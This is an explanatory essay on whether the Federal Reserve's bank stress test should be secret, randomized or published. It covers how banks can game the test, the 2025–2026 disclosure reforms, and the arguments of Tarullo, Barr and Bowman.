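# Secret and randomized regulatory tests as a defense against gaming by regulated firms

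## What gaming a test means, and how the Federal Reserve hid and then published its own

A firm that knows how a regulator's test works can sometimes pass it without becoming any safer. Suppose a bank regulator uses a model to project how much each kind of loan would lose in a deep recession. The larger the projected losses, the more capital the bank must have. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The bank owns $10 billion of loans that would lose 6% in such a recession, as the model correctly projects. It sells them and buys $10 billion of another kind of loan that pays more interest but would lose 9%. The model projects a loss of only 3% on the new loans, because the regulator built it on data from a few quiet years in that market. The bank's projected losses fall from $600 million to $300 million, so it needs less capital, even though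 its actual losses in a deep recession would rise from $600 million to $900 million.

Gaming is any action that improves a firm's test result without improving, or while worsening, what the test is meant to measure. An action with these effects counts as gaming regardless of motive. A banker who buys loans whose risk the model understates, purely for the interest, changes the bank's score and safety in the same way as one who searched the model for weaknesses. But a bank that sells risky loans because the model correctly counts their risk against it is not gaming the test, since it has done what the regulator wanted.

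A firm can deliberately game a test only if the test has an error and the firm knows where it is. A regulator can publish the model so that outsiders can find its errors, or keep the test secret so that firms don't know where the errors are. It can also publish the rules but randomize part of the test, so that even a firm that knows the rules perfectly cannot tell which of its weak spots the test will hit. But banks cannot plan around capital requirements they cannot foresee, and they will struggle to show that the regulator made a mistake if they cannot see the model.

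### What a regulator can hide or leave to chance

A regulator can make a separate choice about each part of a test. The last column below shows what the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank and supervisor of the country's largest banks, chose for its stress test before October 2025. A stress test calculates how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical severe recession.

| Part of the test | Hiding it | Leaving it to chance | The Fed's stress test before October 2025 |
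|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Firms never see the equations | The regulator draws one of several published models | Mostly hidden |
| Questions or scenario | Firms learn the questions when the test begins | The regulator draws from a published pool | Public by February 15 each year, after the date of the balance sheet under test |
| Weights | Firms do not know how heavily each part counts | The regulator draws the weights after firms have acted | No separate weights, since a single capital ratio decides |
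| Timing | Inspectors arrive unannounced | A lottery picks the date | A fixed yearly calendar |
| Who takes the test | Firms do not know whether they are on the list | A lottery picks the firms | Every bank above a set size, yearly or every other year |

In a secret test, the regulator withholds the scoring model, the questions or the weights until the firm has acted. In a randomized test, the regulator publishes the rules and the odds, and chance decides the content, the weights, the timing or the target. For example, a driving examiner who refuses to say what counts as a fault is running a secret test. An examiner who publishes a list of twenty maneuvers and draws three of them on the morning of the test is running a randomized one. The learner's best preparation is then to practice all twenty. A regulator can also combine the methods by drawing questions at random from a secret pool.

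The Fed kept its model secret but never randomized the test. The scenario changed from year to year in ways that banks could not fully foresee, but officials chose it by judgment, without publishing odds or drawing lots. The difference may not have felt large to a bank waiting for its result. The Federal Reserve (2025) acknowledged in a press release that results had varied significantly with the design of the scenario, causing capital requirements to swing from year to year.

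### How the stress test sets a bank's capital

The test uses detailed reports, some of them monthly, that large banks send the Fed on their loans, securities and trading positions. It starts from each bank's balance sheet on a single day, called the jump-off date, which for years was December 31.

The next component is the scenario, a hypothetical path for unemployment, house prices and other variables. The Fed designs its "severely adverse" scenario to resemble US recessions since the Second World War. Its staff set the path of unemployment first, then choose consistent paths for the other variables. In the 2026 scenario, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), unemployment climbs by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%. Banks with large trading operations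 also face a global market shock, a sudden move in market prices that hits their trading positions.

The stress test models then turn the portfolio and the scenario into dollars. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026*, a web page that collects the files for that year's test, sorts them into a handful of families:

- credit risk models, for losses on loans;
- market risk models, for losses on securities and trading positions;
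- an operational risk model, for losses from such things as fraud and lawsuits;
- models of pre-provision net revenue, which is what a bank earns after running costs but before it sets money aside for bad loans;
- aggregation models, which put the pieces together into a capital ratio.

A standard way to project the loss on a loan is to multiply the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank then fails to recover, and the amount the borrower owes. A $100 million loan with a 5% chance of default and a 40% loss on default has a projected loss of $2 million. If the 40% is lowered to 30%, the projection falls to $1.5 million, though nothing about the borrower has changed. A methodology document from the Federal Reserve (2026) lists three notable model updates for the 2026 test, one of which assigns a lower loss on default to certain loans that banks carry at market value.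 A bank that knows these numbers for each loan can tell which loans will have lower projected losses in the test.

The result is the ratio of common equity tier 1 capital, which is roughly shareholders' equity, to risk-weighted assets, in which safer assets count for less. Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives weights of 0% for US Treasury securities, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans. The Fed projects this ratio over a little more than two years of imagined recession and looks for its lowest point.

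From that low point the Fed works out the stress capital buffer, the extra capital a large bank must hold on top of the minimum that applies to every bank. The formula is short:

*Buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends (as a share of risk-weighted assets), and never less than 2.5%.*

A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital has a capital ratio of 12.0%. If the models project $6.0 billion of losses and $3.2 billion of revenue by the worst quarter, its capital falls by $2.8 billion and its ratio falls to 9.2%, ignoring taxes and assuming risk-weighted assets stay constant. The bank also plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends over the next four quarters, equal to 0.5% of risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is therefore 12.0 − 9.2 + 0.5 = 3.3%. With the general minimum of 4.5%, its total requirement is 7.8%, plus a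 surcharge if it is one of the eight US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. A bank that falls below its total requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

If this bank makes the swap from the opening example, its projected losses drop by $300 million, the low point rises to 9.5% and the buffer falls to 3.0%. This assumes that both kinds of loan carry the same risk weight and that the models project the same revenue from each. An accurate model of the second kind of loan would have projected $300 million more in losses than before the swap, and the buffer would have been 3.6%. The bank now holds $600 million less than an accurate test would require, which is a fair measure of what it gained by gaming the test.

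The 2.5% floor limits the reward for gaming the test. A bank with a projected fall of 1.6 points and dividends of 0.5% would have a buffer of 2.1% without the floor, so its buffer is 2.5%. It gains nothing by reducing its projected losses further. It can even add up to 0.4 points' worth of risk that the model captures before its requirement rises.

### What banks could see, 2009 to 2024

The first of these tests was an emergency measure during the financial crisis. In the spring of 2009, the Fed and other US regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and published the result for each one. Ten of them needed a combined $75 billion or so in new capital. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, made the test annual for the biggest banks and required the Fed to publish a summary of the results. The Fed adopted rules to implement this in 2012.

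After that, the Fed disclosed the test in steps, releasing information about scenarios well before models. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), its later proposal to open up the test, describes the earlier steps. In 2013 the Board of Governors, the Fed's governing body, adopted a policy statement on how it designs scenarios. In it, the Board set out the recession approach and reserved the right to add features for risks that looked unusually high at the time. Banks could therefore guess the general shape of the next scenario, and they got the actual numbers by February 15 each year.

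By then it was too late for banks to respond much, because the test used their balance sheets from December 31. Whether or not anyone intended it as a defense, this timing prevented the crudest kind of gaming, in which a bank reads the scenario and rearranges its loans to suit it. A bank could still tailor its balance sheet to the models, because their equations changed little from year to year, and this was mainly why keeping the models secret mattered.

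The Fed partly loosened that secrecy in 2019. It began to publish fuller descriptions of some models, ranges of projected loss rates for groups of similar loans, and the loss rates its models produced on made-up loan portfolios. A bank could compare its own loans with these samples to estimate roughly how the Fed would treat them, but it could not run the models. The Board also updated its scenario policy that year to make scenarios more predictable.

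Until 2020, the test influenced capital mainly through the Fed's power to object to a bank's plans for dividends and buybacks. Each large bank also had to hold a fixed buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. That year the Board replaced the fixed buffer with the stress capital buffer and kept 2.5% as the floor. For any bank above the floor, each tenth of a point in the model's output then counted directly toward required capital. The rule made the test more sensitive to each bank's actual risks, but it also meant that errors in the model could change how much capital a bank had to hold.

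Banks had complained about the hidden models for years. On December 23, 2024, the Board announced that it would propose to disclose the models, take public comment on them and on each year's scenario before it became final, and reduce the swings in capital requirements. Banking groups sued the Fed later that month, arguing that the public should have been able to comment on the models and scenarios all along. The plaintiffs included the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks.

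Accounts differ slightly on what led to the disclosure proposals. Hintze (2026), writing for an association of risk managers, traces them to the lawsuit. But the Board's announcement came before the suit. Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, later said that it had made its commitment "in an effort to avoid litigation." Both accounts could be right if the Fed had already faced the threat of a suit for some time, which seems likely.

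### The models come out, 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve (2025) addressed the volatility first, proposing in April 2025 to average each bank's results over two consecutive years. It also proposed moving the date a new buffer takes effect from October 1 to the following January 1, to give banks longer to adjust.

The larger change came on October 24, 2025, when the Board voted 6 to 1 to put the disclosure plan out for comment, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025). Along with the proposal, and before any final rule, the Board released documentation for every family of model in the test, a list of the changes it wanted to make between the 2025 and 2026 tests, and the draft scenario for 2026. Bowman argued that capital requirements should face public scrutiny.

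In the proposal, the Board also asked whether it should take the more drastic step of writing the models out in words in its regulations. Changing a model would then require the full procedure for changing a regulation. The Board preferred a looser plan, in which it would publish the documentation every year and invite comment only on material changes, meaning those large enough to matter for results.

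Under the timetable that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) set out from the proposals, the Fed would publish a draft scenario for public comment by October 15 each year, the final scenario by February 15 and the model documents by May 15. With the old jump-off date of December 31, banks would have had eleven weeks to adjust their balance sheets to the draft. In a staff memo, the Federal Reserve (2025) paired the comment period with a new jump-off date, September 30. The only reason given in the memo is to make room for public comment, but the change means banks still commit to a balance sheet before they see the scenario.

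The 2026 test fell between the two calendars. Banks could read both the models and the draft scenario from October 24, 2025, more than two months before the December 31 balance sheet date that the test would use. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports that the Board voted on February 4, 2026, to leave every bank's existing buffer in place until 2027, so the test results would not change the buffers before then. Bowman explained that the Fed should first have the chance to fix any faults in the models that the public comments identified. The Board also finalized the 2026 scenario that day, keeping it close to the October draft. A Federal Reserve staff memo on the final version mentions smaller shocks to certain securities and commodities.

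The Fed then ran the test on 32 banks and published the results in June. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that the projected fall in the banks' combined capital was smaller than in any test since 2020. This was the first test in which banks could study the full models beforehand, but the smaller fall is not evidence that they gamed it. The Levy Economics Institute puts the projected fall at 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026, so most of the change came while the models were still hidden. The institute attributes the trend to higher projected revenues, helped by higher long-term interest rates, and not to lower projected losses. If banks had shifted into assets with understated risk, the effect would show up mainly as lower losses. These figures don't rule out some gaming in 2026.

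### The final rules of September 30, 2026

The Federal Reserve (2026) announced on September 30 that it had finalized the changes. The vote was again 6 to 1, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, voted against the changes and warned that they would weaken the test.

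*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 鲍's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes two rules. The first requires the Fed to disclose the scenario and any material changes to the models every year and invite public comment on them. It also updates the testing calendar and the framework for designing scenarios.

It also changes the global market shock. Banks with large trading books will now face two shocks each year, and the Fed will use the larger loss. This makes arranging a trading book around the test somewhat harder, because a position that does well under one shock may do badly under the other. The test is still published, and it is not randomized, because both shocks apply every time.

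The second rule adopts the averaging that the Board proposed in April 2025. If a bank takes the test in two consecutive years, the Fed will set its buffer from the average of the two latest results. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only results from models that have been through public comment. The Fed expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing how much capital banks hold overall.

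Bowman said on September 18 that two provisions of the final framework came from the comments (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). These additions cannot have changed the design much, because Bowman describes both rules as largely the same as the 2025 proposals. On the day it adopted the rules, the Board also opened another 60-day consultation, on the model that projects banks' non-interest income, such as fees. It wants that model to reflect the different ways banks earn money.

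The effect of averaging on a bank depends on whether its test results are improving or worsening. Suppose a bank's projected fall in capital was 2.8 points one year and 1.6 the next, with dividends of 0.5%. Its buffer would be the 2.5% floor based on the latest test alone, but 2.7% based on the average fall of 2.2 points. Averaging therefore requires slightly more capital when results are improving, as the Levy Economics Institute points out in its note of October 14, 2026. The institute worries about the reverse case, in which risks grow and the buffer lags a year behind.

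Averaging also delays part of any reward for gaming. A bank that moves into an underpriced asset for a single test would see only half the effect in its next buffer, and would have to hold the asset through two tests to get the full effect. The 2027 test should be the first in which banks have the published models and their buffers depend on the result.

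## The case for keeping the test secret

The Fed's officials defended its secret models for years before the Board decided to publish them. Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank supervision at the Fed from 2009 to 2017, led the development of the stress test. In his September 26 speech at Yale, *Next Steps in the Evolution of Stress Testing*, Tarullo (2016) ruled out publishing the full computer code. He argued that a bank with the code could tune its portfolio to the model's parameters and take risks that the model measures badly.

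Tarullo contrasted the stress test with a pollution rule. A factory that keeps to an emissions limit has done what the regulator wanted, even if the regulator used a model to set the limit. A stress test model only estimates the losses the regulator cares about, so a bank can lower the estimate without lowering the losses.

Tarullo didn't want to keep the test completely secret from banks. The Fed already published descriptions of its models, and he was considering the release of sample portfolios, which the Fed began in 2019. Banks complained that they couldn't plan dividends around a model they couldn't predict. He answered that the Fed let them revise their dividend plans after they saw their results. That protects a bank from failing the test unexpectedly, but it does little to help a bank predict whether the loans it makes this year will raise its capital requirement next year.

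Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the models for mistakes. Tarullo acknowledged this and pointed to the Model Validation Group, a team of experts who reviewed the models but did not design or run them. This answer seems the weakest part of his case. Such a group can check the equations and the data behind them, but a bank that has made one kind of loan for thirty years may know things about it that nobody at the Fed does.

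Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, a blog post from the same month, defended secrecy by comparing the stress test to a university exam. Professors hand out past exams to help students prepare, but they don't circulate the current one for the class to debate its fairness. The post was a reply to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, which had criticized the Fed's procedures and wanted it to show that banks were actually gaming the test. The bloggers thought the incentive was proof enough, since banks are under constant pressure to raise their return on equity and employ many people to keep their capital needs down. That incentive is a good reason to expect gaming, but it doesn't show how much occurs.

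### What banks could do with a published model

Michael Barr made the case at greater length when the Board voted on the disclosure plan in October 2025, listing ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). Some are about what banks will do once they can read the models, and others are about how a yearly round of public comment will affect the models. The second group would not apply to a regulator that published its models without inviting comment on them.

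The most direct danger of publishing the Fed's models is that banks will move into assets whose risk the models understate. A bank could find these assets by comparing its own estimate of each asset's loss in a recession with the Fed's, which publication would reveal. Barr also objected to new limits on how the Fed can design its scenarios, which he expects to make the test easier to game and less able to probe unusual risks.

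In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, a speech given a month before that vote, Barr (2025) likened full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. The comparison was nearly exact for the 2026 test, because banks saw both the models and the draft scenario in time to rearrange their loans. It fits less well for later years, when, under the Board's proposed calendar, banks would see the models in time to do this but not the scenario.

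The speech also gives Barr's only concrete example of gaming. In the late 2010s, some banks bought what he calls macro hedges, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets pays $10 million for a three-month contract that pays $500 million if share prices halve. If the scenario includes that drop, the bank's projected losses fall by $500 million, and under today's rules its buffer could fall by half a percentage point. But a real recession might take a year to arrive. By then the contract would have expired, and a new one would cost far more because investors could see the recession coming.

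According to Barr, these hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the banks bought them while the models were still secret. They only had to predict that the scenario would be a deep recession, which they could more or less infer from a policy the Fed had published. The episode is good evidence that banks will game a stress test when they can, but much weaker evidence that hiding the models stops them. Barr says supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges through ordinary oversight.

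Tarullo and Barr also worry that banks will copy the Fed's models and neglect their own, a result Tarullo called a "model monoculture." Suppose the Fed's model has a one in ten chance of badly understating the risk of some new product, and the bank's own model has the same chance. Both will miss the risk one time in a hundred if the models err independently, but one time in ten if the bank has copied the Fed's model. This harm doesn't require intent to game the test, since a bank might adopt the Fed's model just to save money.

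Secrecy gives only partial protection, because a bank whose capital depends on a hidden model has good reason to imitate it as closely as it can. Money and Banking assumed that banks were already trying to reverse engineer the Fed's models. Publishing a model makes copying easier and more exact, but much of the incentive to copy comes from the amount of capital at stake.

If many banks study the same model, they may also crowd into the same assets. The loan swap in the earlier example left one bank $600 million short. If all 32 banks in the 2026 test made the same swap, the combined shortfall would be $19.2 billion. The banks would also try to sell the same loans at once in a recession, which would push prices down and deepen everyone's losses. Barr notes that the test leaves out this kind of contagion, so the models would not project the extra losses. Banks can herd under secrecy too, and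 Tarullo said the Fed varied its market shock over time partly to discourage them from holding similar positions that did well under one particular shock.

Barr's remaining worry about banks' behavior is that they would hold less capital if they could predict their requirements, even without gaming the test. Banks hold some capital above their requirement, called a management buffer, partly because they can't be sure how the next test will change that requirement. A bank with a requirement of 7.8% might hold 8.8% if it fears that the next test could add a point. If the published models let it predict its requirement to within 0.3 points, 8.1% is enough. With $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, it can pay the $700 million difference to its shareholders.

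Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar objection to the Fed's plans for steadier requirements. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said, according to the trade news site Banking Dive. But relying on banks' anxiety to keep them well capitalized is odd, since the Fed can openly raise the requirement if it wants the bank to hold the extra $700 million. Averaging results over two years would also make requirements more predictable, even if the models had stayed secret.

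### What public comment could do to the models

Barr expects the comments to push capital requirements down. Suppose the models overstate losses on some loans by $500 million and understate losses on others by $500 million, so that the total is right. Banks comment only on the overstatements, and the Fed corrects them. Each correction is accurate, yet the models now understate total losses by $500 million.

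Academics and public interest groups can comment too, but they don't have the banks' loan records, and they have much less money at stake. The Fed's best protection is probably to search for understated losses as hard as banks search for overstated ones. Barr doubts that it has the staff. He said it was unrealistic, at current staffing levels, to publish models and scenarios, answer comments and then run the test every year.

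The procedure could also make changes so slow that the models stop changing, a problem called ossification. Banks keep creating new products, which a model that was accurate five years ago may not cover. Barr's dissent from the April 2025 plan, *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (2025), cited the published stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which their regulator never updated before the financial crisis.

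In February 2026, the Board voted to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, called this the stagnation he had predicted. The freeze did leave banks with requirements based on old results, but the Fed had still changed its models. In a second dissent that day, Barr complained that several model changes had made the test less severe. That fits his fear of falling requirements better than his fear of ossification. It isn't clear evidence of pressure from commenters either, because the Fed had proposed its model changes in October, before the comment period began.

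Barr thought that the Board should have asked for comment on whether to disclose the Fed's secret models before disclosing them, because disclosure cannot be reversed. Instead, the Board did both on the same day. Waiting a year would have lost a year of benefits if disclosure turned out to be a good idea, but once the models are published, banks keep the information even if disclosure turns out to be a mistake.

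His one exception was that the information loses its value once the models change materially. A regulator therefore risks less by publishing its models if it replaces them often. The argument no longer helps the Fed with its current models, but any regulator that still has a secret test should consider it before publishing.

### What the $115 billion measures

In his October statement, Barr said banks' projected capital ratios would have been about 100 basis points (one percentage point) higher if the Fed had used its new credit, market and operational risk models in the 2024 or 2025 test. That is roughly $115 billion of capital. Readers could easily mistake this effect of the model change for an estimate of gaming.

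The comparison applies the old and new models to the same tests, so the difference comes entirely from the Fed's changes to the models, not from banks rearranging their assets in response to disclosure. One such change concerns securitized products, bundles of loans that investors trade as securities. Hintze reports that the Fed had assumed a bank would need twelve months to sell them in a crisis and now assumes three. The shorter period leaves less time for prices to fall before the sale, so the projected loss is smaller. The Fed could have made this change in secret.

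The $115 billion also excludes the Fed's changes to its revenue models, which its proposal presented as largely offsetting the lower losses. Barr doubted that the offset would last. The new revenue model relies on the banking industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates optimistic. Secrecy wouldn't prevent this kind of gaming, because a bank can skew its estimates without seeing the equations.

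Barr pointed out that the proposal acknowledged that gaming through the published models would increase but did not try to estimate the effect on capital. His own statement does not estimate it either. The case for secrecy therefore rests on plausible mechanisms and a past example, with no measure of how much capital is at risk.

### Barr's fallback: separating the test from capital requirements

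When Barr voted against the final rules, his warning, as 鲍 quotes it, was almost word for word what he had said eleven months earlier. But the models were now public, and those who had wanted to keep them secret had to decide what to do with the test. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, said the test was increasingly hollow and the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements. He would instead use it to find weak spots, challenge banks' assumptions and press them to fix problems.

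Barr had proposed something similar in his September 2025 speech. The test would no longer determine the stress capital buffer, and he would replace the present system with four elements:

- Most large banks would have a fixed buffer, probably the current minimum of 2.5%.
- The largest banks with big trading operations, whose test results have usually called for more than 2.5%, would face another requirement based on the risks in their trading books.
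- The Fed would be free to run several scenarios and change its models as it saw fit. It would keep publishing each bank's results.
- In exceptional cases, the Fed could order an individual bank to hold more capital, using the test as part of its evidence. Barr compared this to a power that UK regulators have.

Barr thinks the legal reason for publishing the models and scenarios would disappear if the test no longer set the buffer. The Fed could then keep new models secret.

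Barr credits the idea partly to Tarullo, whose views had changed considerably since 2016, when he proposed the stress capital buffer in his Yale speech. Tarullo (2024), in *Reconsidering the regulatory uses of stress testing*, concluded that the test had since become diluted and more routine. According to Roland (2024), in *Tarullo, ex-US Fed architect of bank stress tests*, he reached this position "reluctantly" and blamed aggressive bank lobbying, courts hostile to regulation and a bureaucratic Fed. The Financial Services Forum, an association of the largest US banks, disagrees. Its *Pairing words with analysis* examined the test's inputs and results and found no support for the claim that the test had become less dynamic.

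The fixed buffer would remove most of the reward for gaming the stress test, but it would also remove the penalty for taking risks that the test measures correctly. In the earlier example, the loan swap cut the bank's buffer from 3.3% to 3.0%, when an accurate model would have raised it to 3.6%. A buffer fixed by regulation at 3.3% would reduce the bank's shortfall after the swap from $600 million to $300 million. But if the Fed's model rated the new loans correctly, the current system would raise the buffer to 3.6% and leave no shortfall, while the fixed buffer would still leave the bank $300 million short.

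Under a fixed buffer, a bank can choose riskier loans within any group that has the same risk weight, and its required capital stays the same. Those weights are public and rather coarse, so the bank no longer needs to find errors in the Fed's models. The new requirement for trading books would presumably also have a public formula that banks could study. Barr admits that his plan would make requirements less sensitive to each bank's risks. His remedy is the individual capital orders, but he wants to keep them for exceptional cases.

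The test would still have some effect. Investors would see the results, and a bank that did badly might have to pay more to borrow. The 2009 test is encouraging but limited evidence for this: nine of the ten banks that needed capital found it from private sources within six months, but regulators had ordered them to raise it, and the government stood ready to supply the money if investors wouldn't. Publicity alone puts less pressure on banks, and it still gives a bank that cares about its published result some reason to game the test.

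The individual orders would give the test more force, but they would also revive some of the old dispute, because a bank that must hold another $2 billion partly on the basis of a secret model will want to see the model. The Bank Policy Institute has already rejected the plan. Sarah Flowers, its head of capital advocacy, told Banking Dive that the plan was poor policy and inconsistent with both the law and the Board's commitments to a federal court. If the secret tests kept showing that the fixed requirements were too low, Barr would have the Board raise them through notice and comment, the same slow procedure he wants to stop using for the models.

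## The case for publishing the test

Six of the Board's seven members voted for disclosure in October 2025, and the final rules passed by the same margin. Their case is partly about fairness to banks, but more about whether a hidden test can be a good one. In her statement on the 2025 proposals, Bowman listed three faults in the old test: too little transparency, "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and no meaningful way to appeal. She thought the Fed had known about them for years. Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021, also favored more disclosure, and the Fed published fuller descriptions of its models in 2019. The banking associations wanted more disclosure than any of these officials did.

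### Errors that outsiders can find

The Fed forecasts losses in a recession that usually doesn't happen, so it has no actual losses to compare with its projections. The best substitute is to run a past crisis through the equations, which nobody outside the Fed could do while the equations were secret. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec (2018), an economist who had held senior positions at the Fed and JP Morgan, complained that little was known about the models' accuracy because confidentiality prevented independent checks. Using data from the 2008 crisis, he argued that inaccurate and hidden models could lead banks to misallocate their resources at considerable cost. For instance, if a model overstates the losses on one kind of loan, banks need too much capital to make those loans and will make fewer of them.

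Publishing the equations doesn't solve the whole problem. The 2008 banking crisis is the only one of its scale in recent decades, and the Fed's modelers have studied it too, so a model can fit it well and still miss the next crisis.

Outsiders can also check a published model one assumption at a time. For certain loans that banks carry at market value, the Federal Reserve now assumes that a defaulting borrower costs the bank 50% of what is owed, and that companies draw 65% of their unused credit lines. On an unused line of $100 million, the projected loss if the company defaults is therefore $32.5 million. A bank can compare these assumptions with its own records. If its defaulting borrowers drew 50% of their unused lines and it lost 40% of the debt, the loss would be $20 million, and the Fed would have reason to ask why its figure is so much higher.

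Miran, a governor who voted for the proposal, said the stress test had never faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment would bring. That was nearly true, but Goldman Sachs appealed its result in 2024 and won. The Federal Reserve cites the case in its November 2025 Federal Register notice as feedback on the revenue model under the old rules. Bowman's complaint about appeals was therefore a little too strong, because a bank could sometimes get its result changed without seeing the equations. But Goldman is one of the best-resourced banks in the world, and it could contest only its own result.

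Barr replies that banks will report only the errors that hurt them, which is a serious problem for this argument. The Board hopes academics and financial analysts will report the errors that help the banks. They can now search the equations for loss rates that look too low, which was impossible before, but without the banks' loan records they will find some kinds of error much more easily than others.

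### Knowing what a loan will cost in capital

Suppose a bank is considering $1 billion of loans to owners of shopping centers. If the Fed's model projects a 6% loss on them, the loans add $60 million to the bank's projected losses and, for a bank above the 2.5% floor, roughly $60 million to its required capital. If the model projects 9%, they add $90 million. If each dollar of capital costs the bank ten cents a year more than a dollar of borrowed money, the difference between the two projections costs it about $3 million a year, or 0.3 percentage points on the loans' interest rate. A bank that can't see the model has to set that rate before it knows how much capital the loans will require.

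In *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, the staff memo for the October vote, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) said the earlier disclosures did not let banks work this out accurately enough. With the full models, a bank could estimate, before entering a new line of business, how the move would change its buffer. On the wider benefit, the Board says only that less uncertainty could help banks plan and might make them more willing to lend.

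But a bank can also use the same loss rates to search for loans on which the model requires too little capital, and the Fed cannot limit publication to banks that won't. This does harm only where the model is wrong, so the argument from capital planning depends on how accurate the models are and on whether the Fed corrects them faster than banks can exploit them.

### Swings in requirements and idle capital

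The Fed set Goldman Sachs's stress capital buffer at 5.5% in 2023, 6.2% in 2024 and 3.4% in 2025. A drop as large as the one in 2025 would release $2.8 billion of capital at a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. Some of the change came from Goldman's own business and some from a milder scenario, but nobody outside the Fed could run the models to find out how much came from each.

In the earlier example of the management buffer, a bank that feared such swings held $700 million more than one that could predict its requirement. Barr sees that money as protection, but supporters of disclosure see it as idle, because it could support more than $8 billion of corporate loans if the bank held capital equal to 8.1% of each loan.

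Banks might pay out spare capital to shareholders instead of lending it. The February 2026 freeze on buffers made capital requirements about as predictable as they can get. After the June test, 鲍 reports, dividends and buybacks at the large banks passed the record set in 2019. Profits and share prices also affect payouts, so the freeze may have had little to do with the increase. Still, the episode doesn't support the idea that banks lend more when requirements are predictable.

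The volatility argument has a bigger weakness, which is that the Fed could have reduced the swings without publishing anything. With two-year averaging, the newest result replaces the oldest each year, so the average moves by half the difference between results two years apart:

*Change in the average = (this year's result − the result two years ago) ÷ 2.*

If results vary independently from year to year, results two years apart differ by about as much as consecutive results do, so averaging two years' results halves the typical swing. This estimate ignores the 2.5% floor and planned dividends, but it implies that averaging alone would account for the whole reduction the Fed expects from its reforms. The Board also proposed to make its revenue projections less sensitive to a bank's recent performance. That sensitivity is another source of swings, and the Board could have reduced it in secret.

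Bowman treated volatility and transparency as separate problems before she took over supervision. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Bowman shares outline for improving bank stress tests* (2024) lists volatility as the first of her four recommendations and greater transparency as the second. Publishing the test helps a bank see why its capital requirement changed and predict the next change, even if that change is just as large. Banks might then hold less spare capital, but that benefit is already part of the capital planning argument.

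### Who answers for the requirement

Suppose a bank's capital buffer rises from 3.3% to 4.3%, and it needs another $1 billion in capital to meet it. Its loans may have become riskier, the scenario may have become harsher, or the Fed may have changed its models. While the models were hidden, the bank's directors could not be sure which, and neither could a member of Congress who suspected the Fed of being too easy on the banks. The Fed's Board alone sets the requirement, but nobody outside the Fed could hold it responsible for a particular judgment in the models.

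Waller, another governor who supported the change, considered transparency critical because the results help set capital requirements. The Board added in its notice that people may have more confidence that a result doesn't reflect what banks or supervisors wanted. I find this the most persuasive argument for publication because it doesn't depend on banks being treated too harshly. Secrecy can also hide leniency, and critics who think the new models are too lenient can now see which equations the Fed changed.

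Accountability requires the Board to answer its critics, even if it disagrees with them. Miran said that the assumptions behind the draft 2026 scenario looked "largely implausible", and he wanted to see what commenters thought of them. The Board kept the scenario close to the draft, but it published a written response, the Federal Reserve's *2026 scenario review of comments*. Under the old procedure, the Board released the scenario in February, already final.

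### What the Board conceded about gaming

In the economic analysis of disclosure near the end of its November 2025 notice, the Board conceded most of what Barr and Tarullo feared. It accepted that disclosure could make gaming easier, encourage banks to copy its models and slow down changes to them. It also said banks might engage in "window dressing", temporarily cutting whatever the models treat harshly. One of its sources for this is a 2019 Risk.net article on how banks game stress tests, published when the models were still mostly hidden.

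The Board's main safeguards concern timing. Its second reason in the notice for moving the jump-off date to September 30 was to stop banks from adjusting their balance sheets to the published draft scenario. As a result, every test uses figures that are three months older.

The banking associations opposed this safeguard. In their *Joint Trades Letter Stress Test NPR* (2026), posted by the securities industry association SIFMA, they asked the Fed to keep the December 31 date because they expected a new one to make the projections more volatile and cause operational problems. They may be right, but the old date would let banks rearrange their loans after reading the draft scenario, which is a serious risk when the Fed has just published its models.

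The other timing safeguard applies to banks with large trading books. The Fed applies its global market shock to the positions a bank held on a single day. It used to choose that day from a five-month window, which the Board proposed to widen to a full year ending before the draft scenario comes out. The hedge in the earlier example cost $10 million for three months and lowered required capital by $500 million. If each dollar of capital costs the bank an extra ten cents a year, that reduction saves $50 million a year. The bank would need two contracts to cover a five-month window, leaving a profit of $30 million, but four to cover a full year, which would cut the profit to $10 million if the price stayed the same. The wider window therefore makes this gaming less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

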